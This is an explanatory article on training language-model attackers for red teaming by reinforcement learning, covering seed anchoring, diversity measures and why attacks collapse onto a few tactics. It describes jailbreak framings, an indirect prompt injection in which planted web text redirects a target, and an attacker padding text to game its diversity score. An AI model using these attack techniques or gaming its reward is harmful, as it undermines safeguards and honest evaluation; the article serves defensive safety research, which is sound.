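# Do fixed seed prompts keep reinforcement-learned red-teaming models from repeating the same attacks?

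## What is a reinforcement-learned attacker, and what does it mean to anchor one to seeds?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. When the system is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot, which writes by predicting one word after another), the attack is usually a piece of text. A tester types a prompt and looks for a reply that the developer would not want, such as an insult or somebody's private phone number. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) distinguishes red teaming, which looks for weaknesses with an adversarial mindset, from the traditional evaluation of trustworthiness and bias.

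People wrote these attacks by hand at first, and still do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 of them from the AI company Anthropic. But human labor is expensive, which limits how many attacks a team gets and how varied they are. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, therefore proposed having a second language model write the attacks. This second model is the attacker, and the model it attacks is the target, which some papers call the defender or the victim. A team can simply ask a model for attacks without training it, but a reinforcement-learned attacker is trained further, by trial and error against a particular target.

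### The training loop

The loop has four steps. The attacker writes a prompt based on its instructions. The target answers the prompt. A judge, which may be a small classifier or another large language model, scores the answer. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the target misbehaved and 0 if it did not. Finally, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the attacker, making prompts like the successful ones more likely and prompts like the failures less likely, so nobody has to give the attacker examples of good attacks.

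Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker in a fairly typical way. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from a public list, the target answered them, a classifier scored the answers, and the attacker was updated once. Each run lasted 24 rounds and produced 36,864 attacks. The median success rate rose from about 4 percent in the first three rounds to about 40 percent in the last three, even though Tava was also retraining the target to refuse during the run.

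In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that training is meant to raise, here mainly the judge's score. The policy is the rule by which a learner picks its actions. A language model's action is a whole piece of text, so its policy is the model itself, regarded as a set of probabilities over all the texts it might write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the reward usually attaches to the complete text and not to the separate words. When a prompt of two hundred words works, the reward therefore doesn't show which words made it work, and training makes the opening, the framing and the incidental phrasing all more probable.

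Left to chase reward alone, a model can drift a long way from the fluent writer it was at the start. The usual remedy is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting from the starting model. Lambert gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is what the attacker reads, $y$ is the attack it writes, $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the attacker in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much more probable each attack has become than it was under the frozen copy, and averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over the attacks the trained attacker now writes. An attack that is now a hundred times more probable counts as 4.6 in that average, and one whose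 probability hasn't changed counts as 0. A large $\beta$ keeps the attacker near the starting model, while a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. Since the starting model writes fairly varied text, staying near it should keep some of the variety, though the penalty doesn't distinguish changes in attacks or tactics from any other change.

The algorithm also needs some way to decide whether a given reward is good or bad. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward and serve as a baseline. The method that Tava and many others now use, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, does without it. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the task was solving mathematics problems: the model answers the same question many times, and the average reward of those answers becomes the baseline. For an attacker, the "same question" is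 the same starting request. Each attack gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 attacks out of 16 succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success gets a harder push than a common one. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. In Tava's runs the share of groups with anything to teach rose from 39 to 89 percent as the attacker improved.

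Each attack is compared only with the others in its group. It gets credit for outperforming them, but not for differing from them or from the attacks the model writes for other requests.

### What Perez and colleagues saw

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and colleagues (2022) with introducing this arrangement. The 2022 target was a chatbot that DeepMind had built on Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker, also Gopher, wrote questions that might open a conversation. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained to recognise offensive replies.

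The team generated those questions in several ways. With prompting alone, half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7 percent. Fine-tuning the attacker on the questions that had worked raised the rate, and reinforcement learning from that fine-tuned model raised it much further. The team expected that reinforcement learning might make the attacker collapse onto a single high-reward question, so they added a KL penalty to prevent this and tried it at three strengths. They measured variety partly by Self-BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with others in the same set, so a higher score means more repetition.

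| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Paid human testers | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

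At the strongest penalty, the trained attacker did slightly better than the paid humans and was nearly as varied by Self-BLEU, so reinforcement learning alone had reduced variety little. The next small loosening of the penalty doubled the success rate but raised Self-BLEU from 52 to 79, which means the questions became much more alike. At the loosest setting, 78 percent of them contained the word "invisible". The attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because that question reliably drew bad replies. This was a real weakness, but the developers needed to hear about it only once, and they would have learned very little about the chatbot's other faults from tens of thousands of variations.

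The success figures are slightly uncertain because they come from a classifier whose labels matched human labels about 85 percent of the time. Some of the 42 percent may be replies that the classifier labeled offensive but people would not. The evidence for the narrowing is stronger, because the methods rank in the same order on the team's other measures of variety.

The attacker wrote every question in this set-up from the same one-line instruction, which asked for a list of questions to ask someone, so no attempt had its own aim. If one question worked better than the rest, neither the instruction nor the reward gave the attacker a reason to write any other. Only the KL penalty discouraged it from repeating that question.

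### Seeds, goals and tactics

A seed is a prompt or goal, fixed before the attack begins, that the attacker cannot change. Each attempt starts from a different seed. The developers choose the collection of seeds, which they can get from three main sources.

The first source of seeds is prompts that people have written. If a tester got a shop's chatbot to disparage the shop's own teapots, that prompt can seed many attacks with the same aim. Archives like the one from Ganguli and colleagues hold thousands of candidates. In work done at OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*) used another Anthropic collection of human attempts. They had a language model restate each attempt as a goal and a criterion for telling whether an attack had reached it.

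Seeds can also come from a taxonomy of harms, a predefined list of categories often based on a company's usage policy. An entry for unwanted advertising might yield the seed "get the assistant to recommend a brand of toothpaste to someone who asked about the weather". Perez and colleagues did something similar in a separate experiment on bias. They listed 31 social groups, partly from the official protected categories in the United States, and had the model extend the list to 10,000 names before asking the chatbot about them. They used the list to guide ordinary prompting, without reinforcement learning.

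A model can also write the seeds. Beutel and colleagues showed a language model two sample goals and asked for 200 more, as different from one another as possible. One sample goal was to persuade the user to exercise daily, with the criterion "urges daily exercise". Goals generated this way rarely work as attacks when pasted directly into a prompt, but the team wanted the seeds to provide variety and relied on training to make the attacks effective.

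All three sources mostly supply goals, meaning what an attack tries to obtain from the target. An attack also needs a tactic for obtaining it, such as wrapping the request in fiction or claiming a role that would entitle the writer to an answer. An attacker can vary one while repeating the other. Beutel and colleagues describe two attacks that aimed at quite different harms but both asked for a satirical newspaper column. We would count those as two discoveries if we were counting goals, but as one if we were counting tactics.

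In most work so far, the seed fixes the goal and leaves the tactic to the attacker, but developers can seed tactics too. Bullwinkel and colleagues give their attacker a description of a strategy with each objective. They suggest that training with several such descriptions might produce more varied attacks, but they did not try it.

### Four ways to anchor an attack

An attacker given a seed may still produce attacks unrelated to it. Anchoring means tying the attack to the seed through the instructions, the reward or both, and the tie can be loose or tight.

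The exercise goal, which Beutel and colleagues used for indirect prompt injection, shows the differences well. This kind of attack hides instructions in material the target reads on a user's behalf. If a user asks for train times, for example, the target might open a web page where the attacker has planted text, then tell the user to exercise every day. The advice is harmless, but the target has followed the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, which is the failure the red team wants to find.

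The loosest way to anchor an attacker is to put the seed only in its instructions, such as "write something that gets an AI to recommend daily exercise." The judge doesn't see the seed and scores every reply on one general criterion, such as whether it is offensive. The attacker may follow the instruction at first. But an attack that gets the target to recommend exercise gets no reward, while one that ignores exercise and draws an insult gets full reward, so training teaches the attacker to ignore its instructions. The conflict is milder for seeds that describe something offensive, though any offensive reply scores as well as the one the seed describes.

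A stricter setup gives the judge a question specific to the seed, in this case "Does this text urge daily exercise?" Beutel and colleagues use the probability that a language model answers yes as the reward, so the insult now gets no reward. This works only while the specific question determines the reward. When they averaged it with a general moderation score in another experiment, the attacker mostly optimized for the moderation score. Even a purely seed-specific judge scores only the target's reply. The planted text may be a short story about a fitness coach or a forged notice from the user's employer, and if one such device works for exercise, the attacker can reuse it for toothpaste.

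Neither arrangement includes a check on the attack itself. Tava put each request into the attacker's instructions and rewarded only success, regardless of the attack's wording. By the end of training, the attacks for a single request were on average only 61 to 63 percent as spread out as the untrained attacker's.

A third form of anchoring checks the attacker's prompt and rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's intent. How closely the prompt must follow the seed depends on how the check defines intent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the attacker rewrite a seed and rewards it when a classifier gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign. This test is coarse enough that the attacker could turn the exercise seed into a question about baking bread and still earn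 the reward, since both are benign. The test is there to keep a balance of harmful and harmless prompts so that the target does not learn to refuse everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a stricter test, in which GPT-4.1 scores whether the attacker's prompt is faithful to the particular objective, follows the prescribed strategy and is coherent. The bread question would fail this test, while the short story about the coach could still pass if the strategy allowed for fiction.

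The tightest anchor is a similarity reward, which is higher the closer the attack stays to an example that comes with the seed. For the exercise goal, Beutel and colleagues' example is a plain sentence addressed to any AI reading the page. They convert the example and the new attack into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near one another, and measure how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. A light rewording of the example scores high. The short story probably scores lower, although it pursues the same goal, because embeddings reflect wording and framing as well as subject matter. This anchor therefore partly constrains the attacker's tactic, while the looser ones don't.

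It also has the most obvious drawback. Beutel and colleagues multiply the similarity reward by the reward for success, so an attack needs a fair amount of both. Leaving aside a separate penalty for length, a story with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity score of 0.3 earns 0.27. A reworded sentence that scores only 0.6 for success but 0.7 for similarity earns 0.42, so training will favour it. This sacrifices some success to stay near a text that the developers chose for its variety rather than its power. Oddly, they also instruct the attacker to write something different from the example, which works against the similarity reward, presumably to get an attack that resembles its seed without copying it.

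The four forms are only roughly ordered from loose to tight, because they constrain different things and developers combine them. Liu and colleagues check intent but judge success with a general safety classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues combine the instructions, a judge specific to the objective and a fairly strict check on intent, and still report that their attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of framings.

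That result is less puzzling when we separate three kinds of variety: variety in the goals that successful attacks reach, in their tactics, and among attacks that share a seed. An attacker may do well on the first simply because its seeds differ, and badly on the other two. The question for each form of anchoring is therefore which kinds of variety it protects and how much it reduces attack success.

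## How is the diversity of attacks measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers compare attacks by their words, their embeddings, or labels that a model assigns to them. The same set of attacks can look varied on one measure and nearly uniform on another.

### Shared words

Self-BLEU, which Perez and colleagues used in 2022, adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU gives, roughly, the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each attack in turn and uses all the others as its references. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) defines it for a set of attacks $V$ as the average

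$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V} \text{BLEU}(t,\, V \setminus \{t\})$$

A larger set of attacks offers more chances of a match, so its Self-BLEU score indicates more repetition even if the attacker hasn't changed. To correct for this, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* draws 100 random subsets of equal size from each set and averages their scores. Papers also calculate the score differently. Perez and colleagues multiply it by 100. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averages over sequences of one to five words, while *PersonaTeaming* (2025) counts single words only. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when both are called Self-BLEU.

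Word overlap catches copying, such as tens of thousands of questions about being invisible, but it is poor at catching a tactic that the attacker rewords each time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up to the experiment described above, compared pairs of attacks on the same request by the share of their three-word sequences that they did not have in common. This share started at about 0.95 and hardly changed during training. Yet in two of the three runs the spread of the embeddings fell by nearly half, and more than 80 percent of the attacks came to open with the same four words. A shared opening barely affects this measure because four words contain only two three-word sequences, while a 55-word attack contains 53. If two attacks of that length share only the opening, they have 2 of 104 distinct sequences in common, so the share not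 in common is still 0.98.

### Distances between embeddings

Embeddings are less sensitive to exact wording. The usual measure is the mean distance over all pairs of attacks,

$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(a_i),\phi(a_j))\bigr)$$

where $\phi(a)$ is the embedding of attack $a$ and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds a Vendi score, which converts the whole table of pairwise similarities into an effective number of distinct texts.

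The average depends on which pairs of attacks it includes. If an attacker writes 10 attacks for each of 100 seeds, only 4,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs share a seed, so the overall mean almost entirely measures diversity across seeds. It would barely change if the attacker wrote one attack per seed and repeated it ten times, as long as the attacks still differed between seeds.

Within-seed diversity needs a separate calculation for each seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues average the distances among eight attacks on the same objective. Tava goes a step further and divides by the spread of the untrained attacker, which gives Attack Diversity Retention, or ADR:

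$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the mean distance among the attacks written for request $b$ after $u$ updates. Tava computes it on eight attacks for each of 26 requests kept out of training. In one run the average distance fell from 0.221 to 0.143, an ADR of 0.64. The figures of 61 to 63 percent in the previous section are also ADRs. An ADR above 1 means the attacks have spread out, which happened early in two of the runs.

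ADR does not measure how attacks differ from one seed to another. One attacker might use the same fictional framing for every seed, while another uses a different tactic for each seed but repeats it on every attempt at that seed. Their ADRs could be equal, although developers would learn far more from the second attacker's results.

Attack length also distorts ADR. Tava found that even before training, short attacks were farther apart than long ones, with a mean distance of 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. Training then made the attacks longer, in one run from 209 characters to 431. This increase in length could lower ADR even if the model still used all the same tactics.

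Tava therefore added a length-matched version. It sorts pairs into three bands by the average length of the two attacks (under 184 characters, 184 to 244, and longer). It then compares distances only within a band and weights each band by its share of the untrained attacker's pairs. The three runs ended at 0.68 to 0.72 on this measure, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 without matching, so length accounts for perhaps a fifth of the drop. The matching is rough, because the longest band has no upper limit and in two runs it held at least 92 percent of the later pairs. In Tava's follow-up, a similar adjustment removed between a tenth and nearly half of the drop, depending on the run. Some narrowing therefore remains after the adjustment, but its size is uncertain.

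### Taking the goal out

Beutel and colleagues wanted a distance that ignores what an attack is trying to obtain. They take the embeddings of the example attacks in a training batch, one for each goal, and find the directions that these embeddings span. Then they subtract whatever part of a new attack's embedding lies along those directions:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(a) = \phi(a) - \phi(a)P, \qquad P = Q(Q^{\top}Q)^{-1}Q^{\top}$$

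The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions that span the examples. The team calls the remainder after the subtraction "style" and compares attacks by the cosine similarity of their remainders.

A toy example with two coordinates, the first for subject and the second for framing, shows the effect. A story about exercise sits at (0.8, 0.6) and a story about toothpaste at (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different. Without the subject coordinate, both become (0, 0.6), and the distance between them is zero.

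Real embeddings don't cleanly separate an attack's goal from its style. The example attacks have their own phrasing, so subtracting them removes some style along with the goal, and more directions are removed when a batch has more goals. What remains also includes much that isn't a tactic. In one of the team's samples, the attacker's tenth attempt repeats its first question about a capital city, with a slangy cheer added at the end.

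*PersonaTeaming* uses a simpler measure for a similar purpose. It represents each successful attack by its change from the seed prompt and measures the distances between those changes.

### Counting tactics and filled cells

The more direct approach is to name the tactics and count them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 250 attacks from each attacker, along with their seeds and definitions of 35 tactics, and had it pick the dominant tactic in each. The simplest summary is the share of the most common tactic. A fuller one is the effective number of tactics, which is the exponential of the entropy:

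$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $k$. Four tactics at 25 percent each give $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and an effective number of 4. Shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent give $H \approx 0.59$ and an effective number of about 1.8. A plain count would be four in both cases. Liu and colleagues measure entropy in bits and raise 2 to that power, which gives the same answer.

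Tava uses seven families of tactics plus "Other" and divides the entropy by $\ln 8$, so the result ranges from 0 to 1. Late in one run it was between 0.29 and 0.38, about what two equally common families would give.

All these numbers depend on how finely tactics are divided in the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues read attacks from a model trained to keep its word choices varied, and found scenarios involving documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancies. A finely divided list might count these as four tactics. The team saw them as one basic tactic, placing a harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. It's hard to say that either count is wrong.

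A tactic count can also improve while the attacks grow more alike. In one of the earlier runs that Tava reanalysed, the attacks became more evenly spread across families, but the mean distance between attacks that shared a family and a request fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) place each attack in a grid, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one attack. They argue that rewarding varied words or embeddings need not produce attacks that differ in harm category or style, so they measure both directly.

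Coverage doesn't measure how often the attacker visits each cell. If an attacker puts 9,901 attacks in one of 100 cells and one attack in each of the others, its coverage is 100 percent, but the effective number of cells is about 1.1. A cell also counts as filled even if its attack barely works, so Wang and colleagues also report the QD-Score (for quality and diversity), which adds up the harmfulness scores of the attacks in the grid.

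### One template, a hundred seeds

The measures differ most clearly when an attacker applies one template to every seed. Suppose two attackers each write ten attacks per seed for 100 seeds, ten from each of ten harm categories. One attacker wraps every request in the same fictional framing, while the other uses ten different tactics for each seed. In this example, every attack succeeds, each subject and each framing has its own direction in the embedding space, and subject and framing contribute to the embedding in the same proportions as in the toy case above.

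| Measure | One framing | Ten tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 100 | 100 |
| Mean distance, different seeds | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Mean distance, same seed | 0 | 0.36 |
| Mean distance, different seeds, goal removed | 0 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1 | 10 |
| Cells filled, out of 100 | 10 | 100 |

The attacker with one framing reaches every goal. It uses a tenth as many tactics as the other attacker, but its across-seed distance is two-thirds as large. All of that distance comes from the seeds, which the developers supplied. A paper that reported only the first two rows would make this attacker look good.

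A long template makes the attacks' embeddings more similar. In Tava's follow-up, the mean distance between attacks on different requests fell from 0.232 to between 0.124 and 0.178. But a single average can't show whether the attacks share a framing, a length or a subject, so somebody still has to read or label them.

### Padding, encoders and judges

Attacks that score as diverse sometimes look alike to a reader. Beutel and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards novelty. Its attacks were clearly more varied than those of plain reinforcement learning by their metrics, but the researchers found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

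An attacker rewarded for diversity can also exploit the measure. The same team found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, which changes the words and the embedding but not the tactic, so they penalized long attacks. This seems to conflict with Tava's finding that longer attacks lie closer together. The added text is probably different in the two cases. Random padding is new each time, whereas an attacker rewarded only for success may be describing the same scenario at greater length. Either way, a diversity score is hard to interpret without the average length of the attacks.

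The results also depend on which models are used to measure diversity. Tava uses the same embedding model for ADR and for labeling tactic families, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. No person checked the labels. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to label attack styles in their larger experiments, and they list as a limitation that the reasons for its labels can't be inspected because it is a closed commercial model.

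Errors by the judge can be mistaken for findings about which tactics work. If the judge tends to mistake lurid stories for usable instructions, fictional framings will seem to succeed more often than they do, and training will favor them. Tava acknowledges that the classifier's preferences may have contributed to the shift in tactics. The judge affects the count of goals even more directly. One of Beutel and colleagues' attackers succeeded 96 percent of the time according to a general moderation filter, but never according to judges that checked for the specific goal.

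### Diversity and success together

Attacks can easily be diverse if they don't have to work. In the same experiments, the untrained attacker was the most varied and succeeded about 1 percent of the time. Tava therefore counts diversity as reduced only if ADR and its whole 95 percent interval are below 0.75 and the attacker still works. Among other conditions, success on the first attempt must have risen by at least ten percentage points, and no more than 5 percent of the attacks may be invalid. The 0.75 threshold, which corresponds to a loss of one quarter, is a convention.

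Comparing attackers after equal amounts of training can mislead for the same reason. Tava's follow-up included one attacker that learned at the normal rate and another that learned at half that rate. After 12 updates, the slower attacker had a higher ADR (0.995 against 0.891), largely because it had learned less. Only 16 percent of its attacks were succeeding, against 50 percent for the normal one. When Tava compared them at points where each succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time, the order reversed, with an average ADR of 0.75 for the slower attacker and 0.93 for the normal one. Each average comes from a handful of checkpoints in a single run, so we shouldn't conclude that slow learning is worse for diversity.

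"Success" also needs a definition. By the end of that study, every attacker had succeeded at least once in eight tries on every request, so this measure could no longer distinguish between them. The share of individual attacks that worked still ranged from 53 to 84 percent.

Even when success rates are reported with diversity, it matters whether diversity is computed over all attacks or only the successful ones. Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks for a seed. Two succeed, both with the same fictional framing, and six fail, each with a different tactic. The eight attacks are varied, but they reveal only one weakness to the developers. *DiveR-CT* and *PersonaTeaming* compute diversity among successful attacks, while ADR includes every valid attack. In Tava's follow-up, the successful attacks were only 70 to 93 percent as spread out as all valid attacks on the same requests, from the first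 round to the last.

Measuring diversity only among successful attacks leaves out every seed with fewer than two successes, because a distance needs two attacks to compare. Across the updates of Tava's earlier runs, between 5 and 92 of the 96 seeds had enough successes, so early and late averages cover different sets of seeds. An attacker that finds many ways to succeed on five seeds and none on the other 91 can also score very well, so the average can mislead unless it is reported with the number of seeds on which the attacker succeeded.

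## Why does reinforcement learning narrow the attacks, and what could a seed change?

An attacker's range of attacks may narrow because a narrow range scores best on the training objective. Training may also lose variety along the way and produce a narrower attacker than the one that would score best. The mathematics of the KL penalty describes the best-scoring attacker, which shows how much of the narrowing the objective itself can explain.

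### The best attacker for one seed

Take a single seed $s$, and let $r(s,y)$ be the average reward that attack $y$ earns for it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which attacker maximizes the KL-penalized objective given earlier, here called $J(\pi)$. Start from the probability that the untrained model gives each attack, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and divide by a constant $Z(s)$ that makes the results add up to 1:

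$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,y)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

Solving this for $r(s,y)$ and putting the result back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(s) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every attacker. The divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best attacker for this seed.

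The constant cancels when we compare two attacks, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(b \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid s)}\; e^{\,(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

Suppose the untrained model uses two tactics equally often, a fictional framing that succeeds 80 percent of the time and an assumed role that succeeds 60 percent of the time. Their rewards differ by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.2$ the exponential is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so the best attacker uses the fictional framing for 73 percent of its attacks. At $\beta = 0.05$ the exponential is $e^4 \approx 55$, and the share rises to 98 percent. The assumed role then appears in only about one attack in fifty, though developers would want to know about a tactic that works 60 percent of the time.

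GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. Modest differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so at a low $\beta$ the model that best meets the objective is narrow. When two attacks earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same. If the untrained model wrote one of them fifty times as often as the other, the best attacker does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

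*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps any attack from disappearing completely, but this guarantee has little practical effect at the settings people use. Tava's attackers trained with $\beta = 0.005$, where a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward attack by $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$.

### When the best attacker is less narrow

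The 73 and 98 percent figures assume that every attack using a tactic has the same chance of success. That can happen when the target chooses its words partly at random, so the same text may work on one try and fail on the next. But some targets always give the same answer to the same text. Against them, a tactic with an 80 percent success rate has 80 percent of its texts always work and the rest always fail. At a small $\beta$, the best attacker drops the failing texts and keeps the working ones in their original proportions. This leaves 80 fictional-framing texts for every 60 assumed-role texts, so fictional framing makes up 80/(80 + 60), or 57 percent, of the attacks.

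| $\beta$ | Share of the better tactic if each text works by chance | Share if each text always works or always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 57% |

Dymetman calls the limit in the last column the filtered model, meaning the starting model with its failures removed. This model's attacks are fairly varied, and lowering $\beta$ further doesn't narrow them.

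Tava's targets always chose the most probable next word, so the milder column should apply to them, but the attackers narrowed much further than that. In the three earlier runs that Tava reanalyzed for the follow-up study, hypothetical framings made up 7 to 8 percent of all attacks in the first three updates and 10 to 18 percent of the successful ones. If an attacker had only stopped writing failures, the share would have stayed at roughly 10 to 18 percent. By the last three updates, it was 41 to 74 percent. The comparison is rough because Tava kept retraining the target and the figures pool easy and hard requests, but filtering out failures seems far too weak to produce a shift of that size.

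Part of the explanation may be that a neural network can't represent every possible set of probabilities. If it can't match the filtered model, Dymetman argues, a small $\beta$ makes training favor the wrong substitute. In a toy example with five texts, three of which work, one candidate stays close to the filtered model and succeeds 93 percent of the time. Another puts 88 percent of its probability on a single text and succeeds 98 percent of the time. With these numbers, the objective ranks the concentrated candidate higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, because the five-point gain in success then outweighs the loss of nearly all the variety.

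### A second working tactic earns nothing extra

The way training updates the attacker explains the rest of the narrowing. In a GRPO group of 16 attacks with four successes, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If three of the successes use a fictional framing and the fourth uses an assumed role, the fourth gets the same advantage as the other three, even though it reveals a weakness they don't. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) studied the same arithmetic in models that solve mathematics problems. They point out that a model that always gives one correct answer reaches the same maximum reward as one that spreads its responses over every correct answer.

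Indifference alone needn't destroy variety. Suppose 12 of the 16 attacks used the fictional framing, 4 used the assumed role, and each tactic succeeded a quarter of the time. The three fictional successes contribute +5.2 in total and the nine fictional failures −5.2. The one assumed-role success contributes +1.7 and the three failures −1.7 in total, so neither tactic gains on balance.

Researchers disagree about what happens next. Lochab and colleagues model the learner as having a separate score for each solution, which goes up every time the solution appears and succeeds. In a group of 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 30 percent appears about five times, and one with a probability of 10 percent appears once or twice. The more common solution therefore gets more increases, which widen its lead at the next update. In their small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL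 penalty, GRPO concentrated on whichever correct output was ahead at the start. When all outputs started equal, chance differences in the first samples determined which one it concentrated on.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same feedback for reward maximization in general. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its reward minus the current average, then under their model of training

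$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

When outcomes earn equal rewards, the probability of the more likely one grows faster as long as the average reward is below that level. They see the KL penalty as opposing this pressure without removing it. They also tested GRPO on a grid with several equally good destinations, and the policy put most of its probability on one of them despite an entropy bonus.

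*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to chance. In its model of an update, a solution's growth rate depends on its reward and not on how often it appears, so two equally good solutions keep their ratio on average under GRPO. But each update uses a limited sample, so the ratio drifts randomly and nothing restores it. One of the solutions can eventually disappear, much as a harmless gene variant can die out in a small population.

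A large network uses the same parameters for every text it writes, so neither model describes it exactly. How fast the attacks narrow depends on which model is closer, but a rare tactic can be lost under either. If a tactic accounts for 1 percent of the attacks on a seed, a group of 16 attacks has only a 15 percent chance of containing it. In the other 85 percent of groups, the tactic earns no reward on that seed, however well it works.

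### What a seed changes

Without seeds, goals compete with one another just as tactics do. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used PPO, the older method from which GRPO derives, to train an attacker with the same instruction for every attempt. The attacker succeeded 92 percent of the time, but when the team grouped attacks with similar embeddings, its 1,024 attempts contained only about three distinct successful attacks. Prompting a model with examples succeeded on only 2.5 percent of attempts but produced 21 distinct successful attacks.

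Suppose that each attack on one goal has an 80 percent chance of success, each attack on another has a 10 percent chance, and the untrained model pursues both goals equally often. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best unseeded attacker aims 97 percent of its attempts at the easy goal. If each goal has its own seed, the developers decide how often each seed comes up, and the attacker can't change that. The constant $Z(s)$ is also separate for each seed, so an attack on the hard goal competes only with other attacks on the hard goal.

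GRPO strengthens this effect, because it too compares attacks within one seed. If 13 of 16 attacks on the easy goal succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.48. A single success in 16 on the hard goal has an advantage of 3.87, about eight times as much. But the attacker learns nothing from a group with no successes, which describes 19 percent of groups at a success rate of 10 percent and 85 percent at a success rate of 1 percent.

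Entropy makes it possible to separate what a seed protects from what it leaves exposed. Let $G$ be the goal that an attack actually pursues and $T$ its tactic. Then

$$H(G,T) = H(G) + H(T \mid G)$$

The first term measures the variety of goals, and the second measures the variety of tactics among attacks with the same goal, averaged over the goals. If 100 equally likely seeds each give a different goal and the attacker follows them faithfully, the first term is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. It stays at that value throughout training, even if the second term falls to zero.

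| Attacker | Goals, $H(G)$ | Tactics within a goal, $H(T \mid G)$ | Total | Tactics overall, $H(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
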